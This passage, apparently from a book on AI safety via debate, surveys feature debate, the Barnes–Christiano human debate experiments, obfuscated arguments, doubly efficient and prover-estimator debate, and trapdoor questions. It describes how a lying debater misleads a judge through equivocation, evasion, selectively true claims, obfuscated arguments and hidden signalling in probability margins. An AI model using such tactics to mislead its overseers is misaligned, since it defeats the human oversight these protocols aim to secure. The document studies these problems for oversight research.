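*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turned the pixel game into a mathematical model called feature debate. A world consists of an infinite list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a quantity that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature, and each truthfully reveals *N* of them. The judge starts with the correct probability for each possible world and updates on every feature revealed, but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. Each debater is scored on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief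 than its opponent's answer is.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on *N* + 1 features, the outcome can be as wrong as the scale allows. But when each successive feature matters less in a known way, the judge can get close to the truth long before the debaters have revealed everything.

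One of their failure cases is a question that takes more argument to defend on one side than on the other. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on, and the judge thinks each is equally likely to be on or off. All ten are in fact on, and each debater may reveal three facts. The honest debater shows three switches that are on, while the liar reveals facts about something else. The judge gives the other seven switches a 1 in 128 chance of all being on, and sides with the liar. Every fact the liar reveals is true, so the honest debater has nothing to refute. The protocol lacks completeness because the honest debater runs out of turns before it can establish the truth.

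Kovařík and Carey suggested that trainers check whether reversing the order of the debaters changes the result a lot. If it does, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The digit experiment shows how this check could work. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With commitment, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%.

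Feature debate also doesn't let a debater make a broad claim and have its opponent try to refute it, which Kovařík and Carey considered critical to debate. If the honest debater could say that all ten switches are on, the liar would have to name one that is off, and the judge would need to check only that one. Alice's prime counts work the same way.

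## What could new rules repair, and what could they not?

The digit experiment had no human judge, and its debaters could not misreport the evidence. In 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI ran debates in which people argued in words and could lie freely. They found several ways for a liar to succeed and changed the rules to block them, but then found one they could not block.

### Debating physics before a layperson

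Human experts stood in for highly capable AI systems. Two of them debated a question from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that need little mathematics. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble inside is floating in water, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts? One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge, who knew little physics, had to decide which answer was right.

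Barnes and colleagues began with free-text debates, with debaters taking turns writing up to 350 characters. They planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and test whether debates helped the workers more than a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers hurried, and even when the team brought in smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, the debates did not work reliably.

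The team therefore stopped looking for small statistical gains and set a much higher target. It wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, and it wanted everyone involved to feel that the liar was at a fundamental disadvantage. Later, the team accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

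The choice of questions also mattered. A problem about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could convincingly explain why. The team did not expect debate to work when a debater's only reason for an answer is having seen it happen.

The team repeatedly ran debates, identified what had gone wrong and changed the rules. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this. This process is good for discovering tricks, because one clear example shows that a trick exists. It gives weaker evidence that a rule change works, because a more practised liar might still get around it.

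### Tricks and repairs

Debate relies on the honest debater narrowing the argument to a flaw until the judge can see it. In free text, a liar could refuse to follow. During one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied, and the liar pretended not to understand and asked a different question. A more attentive judge would not solve this problem because, as Barnes pointed out to Filan, a layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue.

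To stop evasion, the team divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round is only about one of the challenged objections, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Liars had more to gain from ambiguity in these narrow rounds. Suppose Alice says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both claims are true, but adding them counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the addition is valid, but the second claim is false. Alice can wait to see which part Bob attacks and then choose the meaning that protects it.

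In the physics debates, a liar exploited the ambiguity of the word "iceberg", which could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air pocket. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the tub overflows only if the ice and the air pocket together displace more, and they don't.

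Barnes first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody can prepare for every question. A suggestion from Chelsea Voss led to a better rule, cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever they make a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy of Alice doesn't know which part of her argument Bob is attacking, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids his attack. If it says that "between" excludes 5, Bob attacks the second claim, and if it says that 5 is included, he attacks the addition. If its answers vary, he asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

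Nobody can copy a person, so the team had to imitate this rule. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, the two could replay the debate from the point where the ambiguous term first appeared. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer.

In theory, cross-examination also extends what debaters with unlimited computing power can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in exponential time. In the 2018 game, Alice has to describe the halfway state of a computation in the transcript, so the state must be small enough for the judge to read. With cross-examination, she can commit to a state far too large to write down, because Bob can ask her earlier copy about any single bit of it. However, the rule rewards a debater for agreeing with its own earlier copies while being unpredictable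 to its opponent, which is also a copy of it. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium.

A liar can also mislead the judge with claims that are all true. Alice might truthfully say that hotels in Bali cost half as much as hotels in Alaska and let the judge conclude that the whole trip is cheaper, even though the higher airfare outweighs the savings on hotels. Bob has no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added another question to each round: given everything said in this round, which answer is better? Bob can make that question the subject of the next round and explain what Alice left out.

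They also stopped asking judges whether individual claims were true, and instead asked them to choose the better of two answers to a question. Some claims are not clearly true or false, such as "The king of France is bald" when France has no king.

Someone also has to choose which claim the debaters discuss next. If the chooser is picked at random, a liar can use each turn to send the debate back to the same question, so that it never reaches anything the judge can settle. Even a draw helps the liar, because a method that keeps producing draws is useless. Under the revised rules, a debater gives up a small part of its score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is does this a few times, reaches the flaw and gains more points than it gave up. A liar who does this against an honest argument only loses points, because there is no flaw to reach.

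Debates about probabilities required a different scoring system. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98 debates out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. The liar then outscores the honest debater by about 0.02 points in each of the 98 debates where the claim is true, but falls behind by about 5.3 points in each of the other two. Over 100 debates, the liar finishes more than 8 points behind.

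Another rule deals with claims that depend on each other. Suppose Alice's argument needs both A and B, and Bob has good reason to think they can't both be true but doesn't know which one is false. If he gives each a probability of 50%, the judge may think there is a 25% chance that both hold. The rule lets Bob say instead that A is 50% likely, and that B is certainly false if A is true.

### Why these repairs are auxiliary

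In most of these cases, the honest debater knew what was wrong but could not show the judge under the old rules. The new rules let it use that knowledge. They left the central claim unchanged, and nobody had to exclude questions to protect it.

Barnes told Filan that the team kept asking whether each failure was "something we can fix with a tweak of the mechanism" or a fundamental problem. She thought they had fixed the problems of ambiguity and of debaters avoiding the flaw. By Lakatos's standard, cross-examination looks like the most progressive repair. The team introduced it to stop people from equivocating about icebergs, and it also enlarged the class of problems that debate can settle in theory.

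The rule about dependent claims lets Bob say that Alice's argument fails somewhere, but it doesn't help him find where. If the judge doesn't trust Bob's other reasons, Bob still needs to point to the error.

### A flaw that nobody can find

An early sign of trouble came when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she argued from Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) that one pipe had higher pressure and squirted farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules at the time, the judge had to treat an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

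The judge could have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But then the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other. Debate is meant to spare judges that task, because they are unlikely to do it well in subjects they don't understand.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the general problem and called such arguments obfuscated. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which few steps are wrong, because the argument is too large to search. Bob can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

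They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has published. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. Bob runs a primality test, which can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. Alice then picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but he can't always tell which. If he could, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and factoring the number takes far more computation than he has.

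Alice, too, can claim that Bob's proof contains an error she can't find. Whichever side is honest, the judge sees one debater defend a long argument while the other insists that it has a mistake somewhere. Any small step of Bob's proof that the judge checks is correct, and so is almost any small part of Alice's argument, such as the claim that no factor lies in some narrow range.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob can explain that finding an error in a proof of this kind is much easier than factoring the number. Alice's failure to find an error is therefore evidence that the proof is sound, while Bob's failure to find a factor shows very little. They were more worried about arguments where the difference in difficulty is less obvious. Mathematicians, for example, have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

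### How to build an obfuscated argument

An obfuscated argument does not have to involve cryptography. Barnes and Christiano gave a logical recipe that works for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that Bob thinks is 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these two claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in logic because it says only what follows if A is true. Bob doesn't know whether A is true, so he doesn't know which claim to attack. Alice can then split each claim in the same way, using new statements that are just as uncertain. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

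| Times Alice splits every claim | Claims at the bottom | Chance that a given claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

In an ordinary debate, Alice looks for supporting claims that an honest debater might make. Each claim should probably be true if her answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After she repeats this search enough times, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough substantial false assumptions to support her answer easily.

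Alice doesn't need to know more than Bob. Barnes and colleagues showed this with a counting problem similar to the one about primes. Suppose both debaters know the total for a long range but can only estimate the figures for most of its parts. Alice adds eight to the true total. Each time she splits a range, she adjusts the two estimates to add up to her figure, so the excess is about four in each half and two in each quarter. After ten splits, the debaters can count each of the 1,024 short ranges exactly, but only about eight of Alice's figures are wrong. If Bob picks a half at random each time, he reaches one of those eight in fewer than 1% of debates.

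### What the judge sees

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They drew some of these arguments, for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, as trees in which each claim rested on the claims below it. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without examining every claim.

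Barnes and Christiano also drew two honest arguments for comparison. Each already had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The debaters barely disagreed about the claims at the bottom. In the largest disagreement, one gave a probability of about 100% and the other gave 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

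These small differences matter because doubts add up. Suppose an argument has 30 independent steps, all of which must be right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 97% chance. At 99% per step, this falls to 74%, and at 96% it falls to 29%. A judge who can't distinguish 96% from 99.9% on a question of physics can't tell whether to trust the argument.

Barnes and Christiano considered other ways to recognise an obfuscated argument. Such an argument usually differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, but an honest expert who reached an answer by intuition may also have to construct a different argument that a layperson can follow. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on many steps all being right, but honest arguments can be like that too.

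A commenter suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will be messy and another clean, but be unable to prove this to a stranger.

### Small arguments and robust ones

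If neither debater can locate the flaw, the judge can only check steps at random. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, one random check finds the flaw 0.1% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding it, the judge has to check 900 different steps. At that point, debate offers no advantage over having the debaters write out their whole arguments and having a model trained to imitate a human checker read every step.

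Now suppose that the conclusion can be false only if at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong. If it is false, each random check has at least a 10% chance of finding an error, so 22 checks have at least a 90% chance of finding one (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90).

Li and colleagues give a more concrete example. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject, two thirds by her count, are correct and support it. If there is no such majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be wrong or fail to support the assumption. Checking one of them at random therefore exposes her at least 25% of the time, and checking eight does so about 90% of the time. But if she claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one would overturn her majority, and Bob may have to check all 50.

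Barnes and Christiano concluded that they could trust an argument only if it was small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it had many flaws.

### What they conceded

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything a model knows for which a human-understandable argument exists, even if the argument is far too large to write out. They expected real debaters to have limited computing power, but had hoped that the models' clever ways of representing a problem would lead them to the parts of the argument that mattered. They now thought this hope was "overly optimistic".

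Barnes and Christiano argued that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computations, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, whereas the earlier hope was to reach NEXP. MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but may be lying, gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. MA is similar to NP, except that Arthur may toss coins and accepts a small risk of error.

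This matters outside complexity theory because experts often know more than they can prove to a layperson. Their concepts let them reason in a few steps where a layperson would need hundreds. They may also trust those concepts because of long experience, which is hard to convey in a step-by-step argument. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions depend on arguments that are too large and too fragile to check. They began looking for ways to trust what a model learns from data instead of verifying each conclusion by debate.

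They did not withdraw the theorems about PSPACE and NEXP, which still hold for debaters with unlimited computing power. They still thought debate might verify arguments too large for people to understand unaided, provided the arguments were small compared with the computation used in training. A commenter proposed that both debaters first write out their full arguments and then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this would work and was close to how she imagined running debate in practice, but that it would not go beyond MA.

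Barnes and Christiano also did not claim to have proved that the problem would appear in trained models. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that a liar could do this. They had constructed some of these arguments and judged by eye that a person could get good at making them with practice. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that honest play might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that a liar could often create this situation in ordinary language.

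### Does soundness fail, or completeness?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a protocol designed to resist obfuscation. Barnes commented in response that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem. This may seem odd, because in the examples a liar gets away with a false answer, which is a failure of soundness.

Which property fails depends on what the judge does when nobody can find a flaw. Under the 2019 rules, the judge accepted the argument, so obfuscated lies could succeed. If the judge instead rejected every large argument that a few errors would overturn, the lies would fail, but so would true answers supported by the same kind of argument. Barnes is right that soundness is easy to get this way, but it is hard to keep it without rejecting so many true answers.

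Alice has a reason to be honest only if Bob defeats her lies more often than her true answers. If the judge can't distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one, Bob defeats both about equally often. He rarely succeeds if the judge accepts unrefuted arguments, and usually succeeds if the judge rejects them. Neither policy gives Alice a reason to prefer the truth when her answer depends on such an argument, though rejecting these arguments avoids rewarding her false answers.

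Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation in the prover-estimator protocol, which rejects a true answer if every workable argument for it is too sensitive to small changes in its parts. The protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones.

Debate can survive even if it cannot defend truths that nobody knows, such as what Plato ate on a particular day. But with obfuscation, the debaters may know the answer and still be unable to defend it. This damages the core of the agenda more than the tricks with icebergs did, because the purpose of debate is to draw out what the models know.

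### Two hopes and a lower bound

In an earlier comment on the same announcement, Barnes described two kinds of hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments will rarely matter in practice. They may be hard to build for most false claims, and she found it plausible that her own recipe for building them would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. Alternatively, compact and robust arguments may support most of what debaters know. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

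Barnes thought there were clear exceptions, such as Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a system learns to translate without seeing matched pairs of sentences. The system's only evidence that a translation is right may be that it fits patterns across an enormous amount of text. But such cases could be relatively rare.

The second hope is for a protocol that can detect when the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. Bob's primality proof meets this condition, unlike Alice's claims about factors. Mathematical concepts let the debaters quickly tell whether a step in the proof is correct, so their failure to find an error is evidence that the proof is correct. Such a protocol would let judges trust some large and fragile arguments. It would still miss anything a model has learned but can't support with an argument people understand.

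There is little evidence about how common the problem is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose naturally in the human experiments, and suggest that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. But those experiments used a narrow set of physics questions. In his reply to Barnes, Irving said later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes favoured experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate and have to reach the right answer very reliably. Researchers who look only for a small improvement over a baseline need many debates, so they have to spend little on each one and keep it shallow.

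Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." By then, he had helped design doubly efficient debate and prover-estimator debate in response to it. He thought there was a good chance that any method of scalable oversight would face the problem once AI systems went beyond what people could reliably supervise. Amplification has a similar weakness. According to Barnes, a model can split a question into subquestions that it doesn't know how to answer, and people can't always recognise a bad split without examining the whole tree.

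In October 2026, Li and colleagues proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable for a large class of protocols. These protocols treat human judgement as a black box. They can use people's answers to individual questions, but not any knowledge of how people reach them. Suppose an argument splits in two ten times and ends in 1,024 separate claims, all of which must be true. Under any protocol in this class, an honest Bob and the judge together need at least 820 of those answers to decide correctly 90% of the time.

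This does not affect Barnes's first hope, because debaters may often have a more robust argument available. The second hope requires something outside the proof. One possibility Li and colleagues mention is that a protocol might let Bob exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since he can solve the same problems she can.

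## What did doubly efficient debate keep, and what did it give up?

The 2018 theorem relied on an honest debater with unlimited computing power, and obfuscated arguments are an example of what can go wrong without it. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on a restricted class of questions, an honest debater with realistic limits can win with little more computation than it takes to answer the question, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

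### Human judgement as an oracle

In complexity theory, an oracle answers any question in one step, without showing how it found the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced the algorithm *H* from the 2018 theorem with a human-judgement oracle, which answers yes or no to single small questions. The oracle can also represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

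The debaters argue about the result of following a list of instructions, some of which call for human judgement. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and then do the statistics. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement, which the paper models as an oracle. If following the instructions takes *T* steps, it may need up to *T* human judgements.

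Debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say, using what they learned in training, and they may lie about their predictions. The judge consults it by asking a real person. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so a debate could involve a million predicted judgements and one real one.

In this theory, the correct answer is whatever the instructions would produce if people answered every question. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) explains that this procedure is impractical to run in full, so the debate has to skip most of its steps. Because human answers define the correct answer, the theorem can't correct human mistakes. If people consistently misjudge some kind of study, the debater who predicts that misjudgement counts as honest.

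### One wrong step

Debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater finishes in polynomial time and the judge's work grows at most in proportion to the length of the question. Ideally, the number of human judgements does not grow at all. The dishonest debater may use unlimited resources.

The simplest protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer, including her predictions of human judgements.
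2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's answer is false, Bob follows the instructions himself and compares his record with hers. The records end differently, so Bob can point to the first step where they differ. Alice's error must be in that step, because everything before it agrees. For example, she may have discarded an inconvenient study by claiming that people would find a clear flaw in it. The judge asks someone whether the study has that flaw, and Alice loses when the person says no.

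If Alice's answer is true and she has followed the instructions, every step is correct, so Bob loses wherever he points.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help a liar here, because Bob can check every step Alice has written, however cleverly she chooses the false one. Lying also takes Alice at least *T* steps, because she has to write them all out. The honest debater needs about *T* log *T* steps, up to a constant factor, and log *T* is about 20 for a computation of a million steps.

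The judge doesn't have to read the whole transcript, and its time grows only with the length of a single oracle question and the logarithm of *T*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this selective reading as part of cross-examination, along with questioning separate copies of the debaters. Without cross-examination, they use a version of the halving method from the 2018 theorem, and the judge's time then also grows with the memory the computation uses.

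Under the protocol, Alice can no longer win by just saying that no setting of her machine's 100 switches lights its lamp. She has to write out an argument, and if the only one available is to try all 2^100 settings, she can't do it, whether her claim is false or true. If she says that some setting does light the lamp, she has to name it and trace the wiring.

Complexity theorists use the word "witness" for the setting Alice names. In practice, a witness might be a plan and the reasons for it. The theorem limits the computation needed to defend a witness Alice already has, but not the computation needed to find one.

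### When people disagree

Two people may answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also considered an oracle that picks a person at random. A question might then have a 75% chance of getting the answer "yes".

At each step, Alice now states the probability of a "yes". A random draw then decides which answer the computation continues with, but neither debater can be trusted to make the draw alone. Each debater therefore asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, which is random as long as either number is. For example, if Alice states 0.75 and the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes".

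This solves the problem of the 100 heads in a row, which Alice could report in the 2018 game without making any step that Bob could call false. She no longer controls the tosses. She can still lie about the probability of heads, but Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute her figure. The judge then asks many people the question and compares the share who say "yes" with that figure.

Small errors in the probabilities could still add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires a limit on how sensitive the final result is to them. If no oracle probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than *K*δ, for some number *K*. An average over a population meets this condition easily, because errors of one percentage point in the answers move the average by at most one point. Whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even is much more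 sensitive to errors. With 1,000 people and a 1% chance of error in each answer, the result is hardly better than a coin toss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that such a calculation means little anyway, since any real survey contains small errors.

The number of human judgements and the honest debater's work both grow with *K*². This factor is 100 if *K* is 10 but a million if *K* is 1,000, in which case the protocol saves no human judgements on a computation of a million steps. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repetition can raise this figure. For example, it would win a majority vote over 101 independent debates about 98% of the time.

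A constant number of judgements can still be enormous. Even if *K* is 1, the published formula requires the judge to collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, but the theorem shows only that the number of answers does not increase as the computation gets longer, not that the protocol is practical.

The judge also has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities, and Holland and colleagues show how this margin can be used to send hidden information. As a partial remedy, they have the judge check whether her errors persist across many rounds. This adds to the judge's work but not to the sampling that the debaters do in each round.

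In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), Irving announced a proof of the noisy version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He called it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to the code, the proof covers correctness and measures time only by the number of oracle questions. It also takes the random draws as given, so the debaters don't have to produce them. The computer check guards against mistakes in the derivation, but it doesn't test whether people behave like the oracle.

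### Why the theorem must work for any oracle

A theorem in complexity theory seems to make the second debater unnecessary, because it shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A × B. The judge can then test the prover's claims at values such as A = 5 and B = 7, which have no logical meaning but are very likely to expose a false claim.

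This method fails when the computation includes human judgements, because the judge would also need to know how a person answers questions at these extra values. A computer can store any question as a string of zeros and ones, but a string with a 5 in it doesn't represent a question, so no one can answer it.

A result relativises if it remains true when the debaters and the judge all have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, quote the view of AISI's alignment team that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. This is because nobody knows the inner workings of human judgement, and a theorem that holds for every oracle also holds when the oracle is human judgement.

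The 2018 debate theorem relativises. Its debaters take turns filling in a formula, and the judge evaluates the formula at the end. If evaluating it requires a human judgement, the judge can ask for one, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

The second debater helps by showing the judge where to look. Suppose a computation uses 1,000 human judgements, and a single wrong one would change the result. Chen and colleagues explain that a judge with only one untrusted prover would have to check every judgement. If the second debater, Bob, is honest, the judge checks only the one he points to. Some protocols work with a single prover, but only for special kinds of computation or oracle.

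Relativisation also has a cost, because Li and colleagues' lower bound applies to protocols that treat human judgement as a black box.

### How much the judge must read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that the judge need read only a logarithmic number of bits. The converse also holds: debate can efficiently settle any question that a judge can settle by reading so few bits. These questions make up PSPACE/poly, an extension of PSPACE in which the judge may also use a fixed set of hints for each question length.

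The proof that so few bits are enough takes the protocol in which a debater points to one wrong step and applies it to the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out how the judge would get from the transcript to a verdict. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the question's length, or about 20 bits for a million-bit question. Choosing at random which bits to read can lower this minimum by at most about three bits.

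The result does not extend the 2023 theorem, because it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list bounded debaters and human-value oracles among the open problems. The count also does not measure how hard each bit is to judge. A lawyer may need an afternoon to decide whether a contract is fair, even though the answer is a single bit.

### The price of writing everything down

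The 2023 protocol works because Alice has to present her whole argument, and each step must be one that people could judge if they had enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues called this "a significant sacrifice" in their later work on prover-estimator debate. For example, if Alice has written a large change to a computer program, she must also explain how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

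This is close to the limit that Barnes and Christiano accepted for bounded debaters in 2020, the class MA, in which the judge checks a written proof. The 2023 theorem covers problems in MA with a human-judgement oracle, if *K* is small. It greatly reduces the work people must do to check such proofs, but it does not help with arguments that are too long to write.

An argument that an AI can follow may have no version of manageable length for people. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay that shares two authors with the 2023 paper, examines the best case for the opposite view. AI reasoning and human judgement are both computations, and according to a widely held thesis, any computer can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. The human version of an argument should therefore be at most polynomially longer than the AI version. But even the hundredth power of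 the AI version's length counts as polynomial. A model may also learn a quick rule of thumb from its training data that people could check only by going through an amount of text comparable to the whole dataset.

Much smaller gaps also cause trouble. Suppose the AI's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each step expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Alice then has to write a million steps. With recursive debate, she would write only 2,000. She would write the 1,000 steps of her own reasoning, Bob would pick one, and she would expand it into 1,000 smaller steps. Bob would then pick one of those for the judge to check.

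| Levels of detail | Steps if Alice writes everything | Steps with recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000,000 | 3,000 |

### How recursion brings obfuscation back

To study recursive debate, the 2024 essay adds a second oracle, which represents what the AI systems know. Both oracles can now answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The AI oracle can answer everything the human oracle can, and more. Each answer it gives has an explanation in steps that people can judge, although the explanation may be long.

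Alice can now lie in a new way, by writing 1,000 steps whose answers neither debater knows and giving each a confident yes or no. In the worst case, exactly one answer is wrong, and Bob doesn't know which. To be sure of finding it, he would have to expand all 1,000 steps, which brings the total back to a million.

The 2023 protocol avoids this because it assumes that both debaters can predict the human answer at every step, so Bob can check every step he meets. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems may not know human judgement that well, and asked whether approximately correct predictions would be enough. Their conference slides still list obfuscated arguments as future work.

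### Trapdoor questions

The 2024 essay also proposes a way for Bob to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. He can write a new question of the same kind instead of attacking a step, and build it so that he secretly knows the answer. This hidden knowledge is called a trapdoor. He then puts the question to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate.

If the copy can't answer correctly, Bob can move the debate to his own question and win, because he knows the answer. If the copy does answer correctly, Alice can apparently solve such questions. Bob is as capable as she is, so he should be able to solve the questions in her transcript and find the wrong step. For example, when Alice makes false claims about the factors of RSA-2048, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask the copy about the product's factors.

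The idea works only if Bob can create questions with trapdoors and Alice's copy can't distinguish them from the questions that come up in real debates. The first condition can easily fail. For example, a hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. Suppose the task is to take the first half of an input and find a second half that makes the output equal a fixed target. Bob can't create an example with a known solution, because finding one is just as hard for him. But if each question comes with its own target, he can choose both halves, compute the output and use that as the target.

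Another idea would let Bob create a trapdoor for any question that a program can check. He chooses a program and a possible solution. If the program rejects the solution, he reverses the program's verdict, so he has a valid solution either way. But for his questions to blend in, the reversed versions must also be reasonably common in real debates, and some of them are far harder than the originals. For example, a computer can quickly determine whether a road map has a route of at most a given length between two towns. If Bob reverses the check, the question becomes whether there is a longer route that visits no place twice. That problem is NP-hard, so bounded debaters could not be expected to solve it.

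A reader raised the simpler objection that Alice's copy could answer "I don't know." A co-author replied that this would count against Alice only if Bob's question were known to be about as hard as the ones in her transcript. The team had not found a useful way to state that assumption formally, so they could not make the protocol work.

The same author thought that milder obfuscation was common but easier to handle. If someone asks for the best flight to Bali, Alice may stop searching early and defend the best one she has found. Giving Bob more time to search could expose this. Factoring is harder to handle because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is very wide.

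### Which part of the central claim is now a theorem

| | 2018 theorem | Doubly efficient debate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing power | Unlimited | Slightly more than it takes to solve the problem |
| Dishonest debater's computing power | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Human judgements needed | May grow polynomially with the computation | A fixed number, if *K* is fixed |
| Judge's answers | Always the same | May vary at random |
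| Questions covered | All of PSPACE | Those with an argument that a debater can write out in steps people can judge |

Doubly efficient debate drops the assumptions that the honest debater has unlimited computing power and that the judge always gives the same answer. The case for honesty holds without them, so they were auxiliary. The theorem instead relies on a demanding form of factored cognition, in which the debater must produce the entire breakdown into human-sized steps, and on debaters that can predict human judgement very well.

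The computation reading of "harder to lie than to refute a lie" is now a theorem for these questions. A liar has to write *T* steps, and the honest opponent needs only about *T* log *T* steps to find the false one. The payoff reading also holds, because a bounded debater that argues for the right answer is more likely to win than to lose, whatever its opponent does. This guarantee applies equally to defending a true answer and refuting a false one, so the theorem covers both halves of the core claim.

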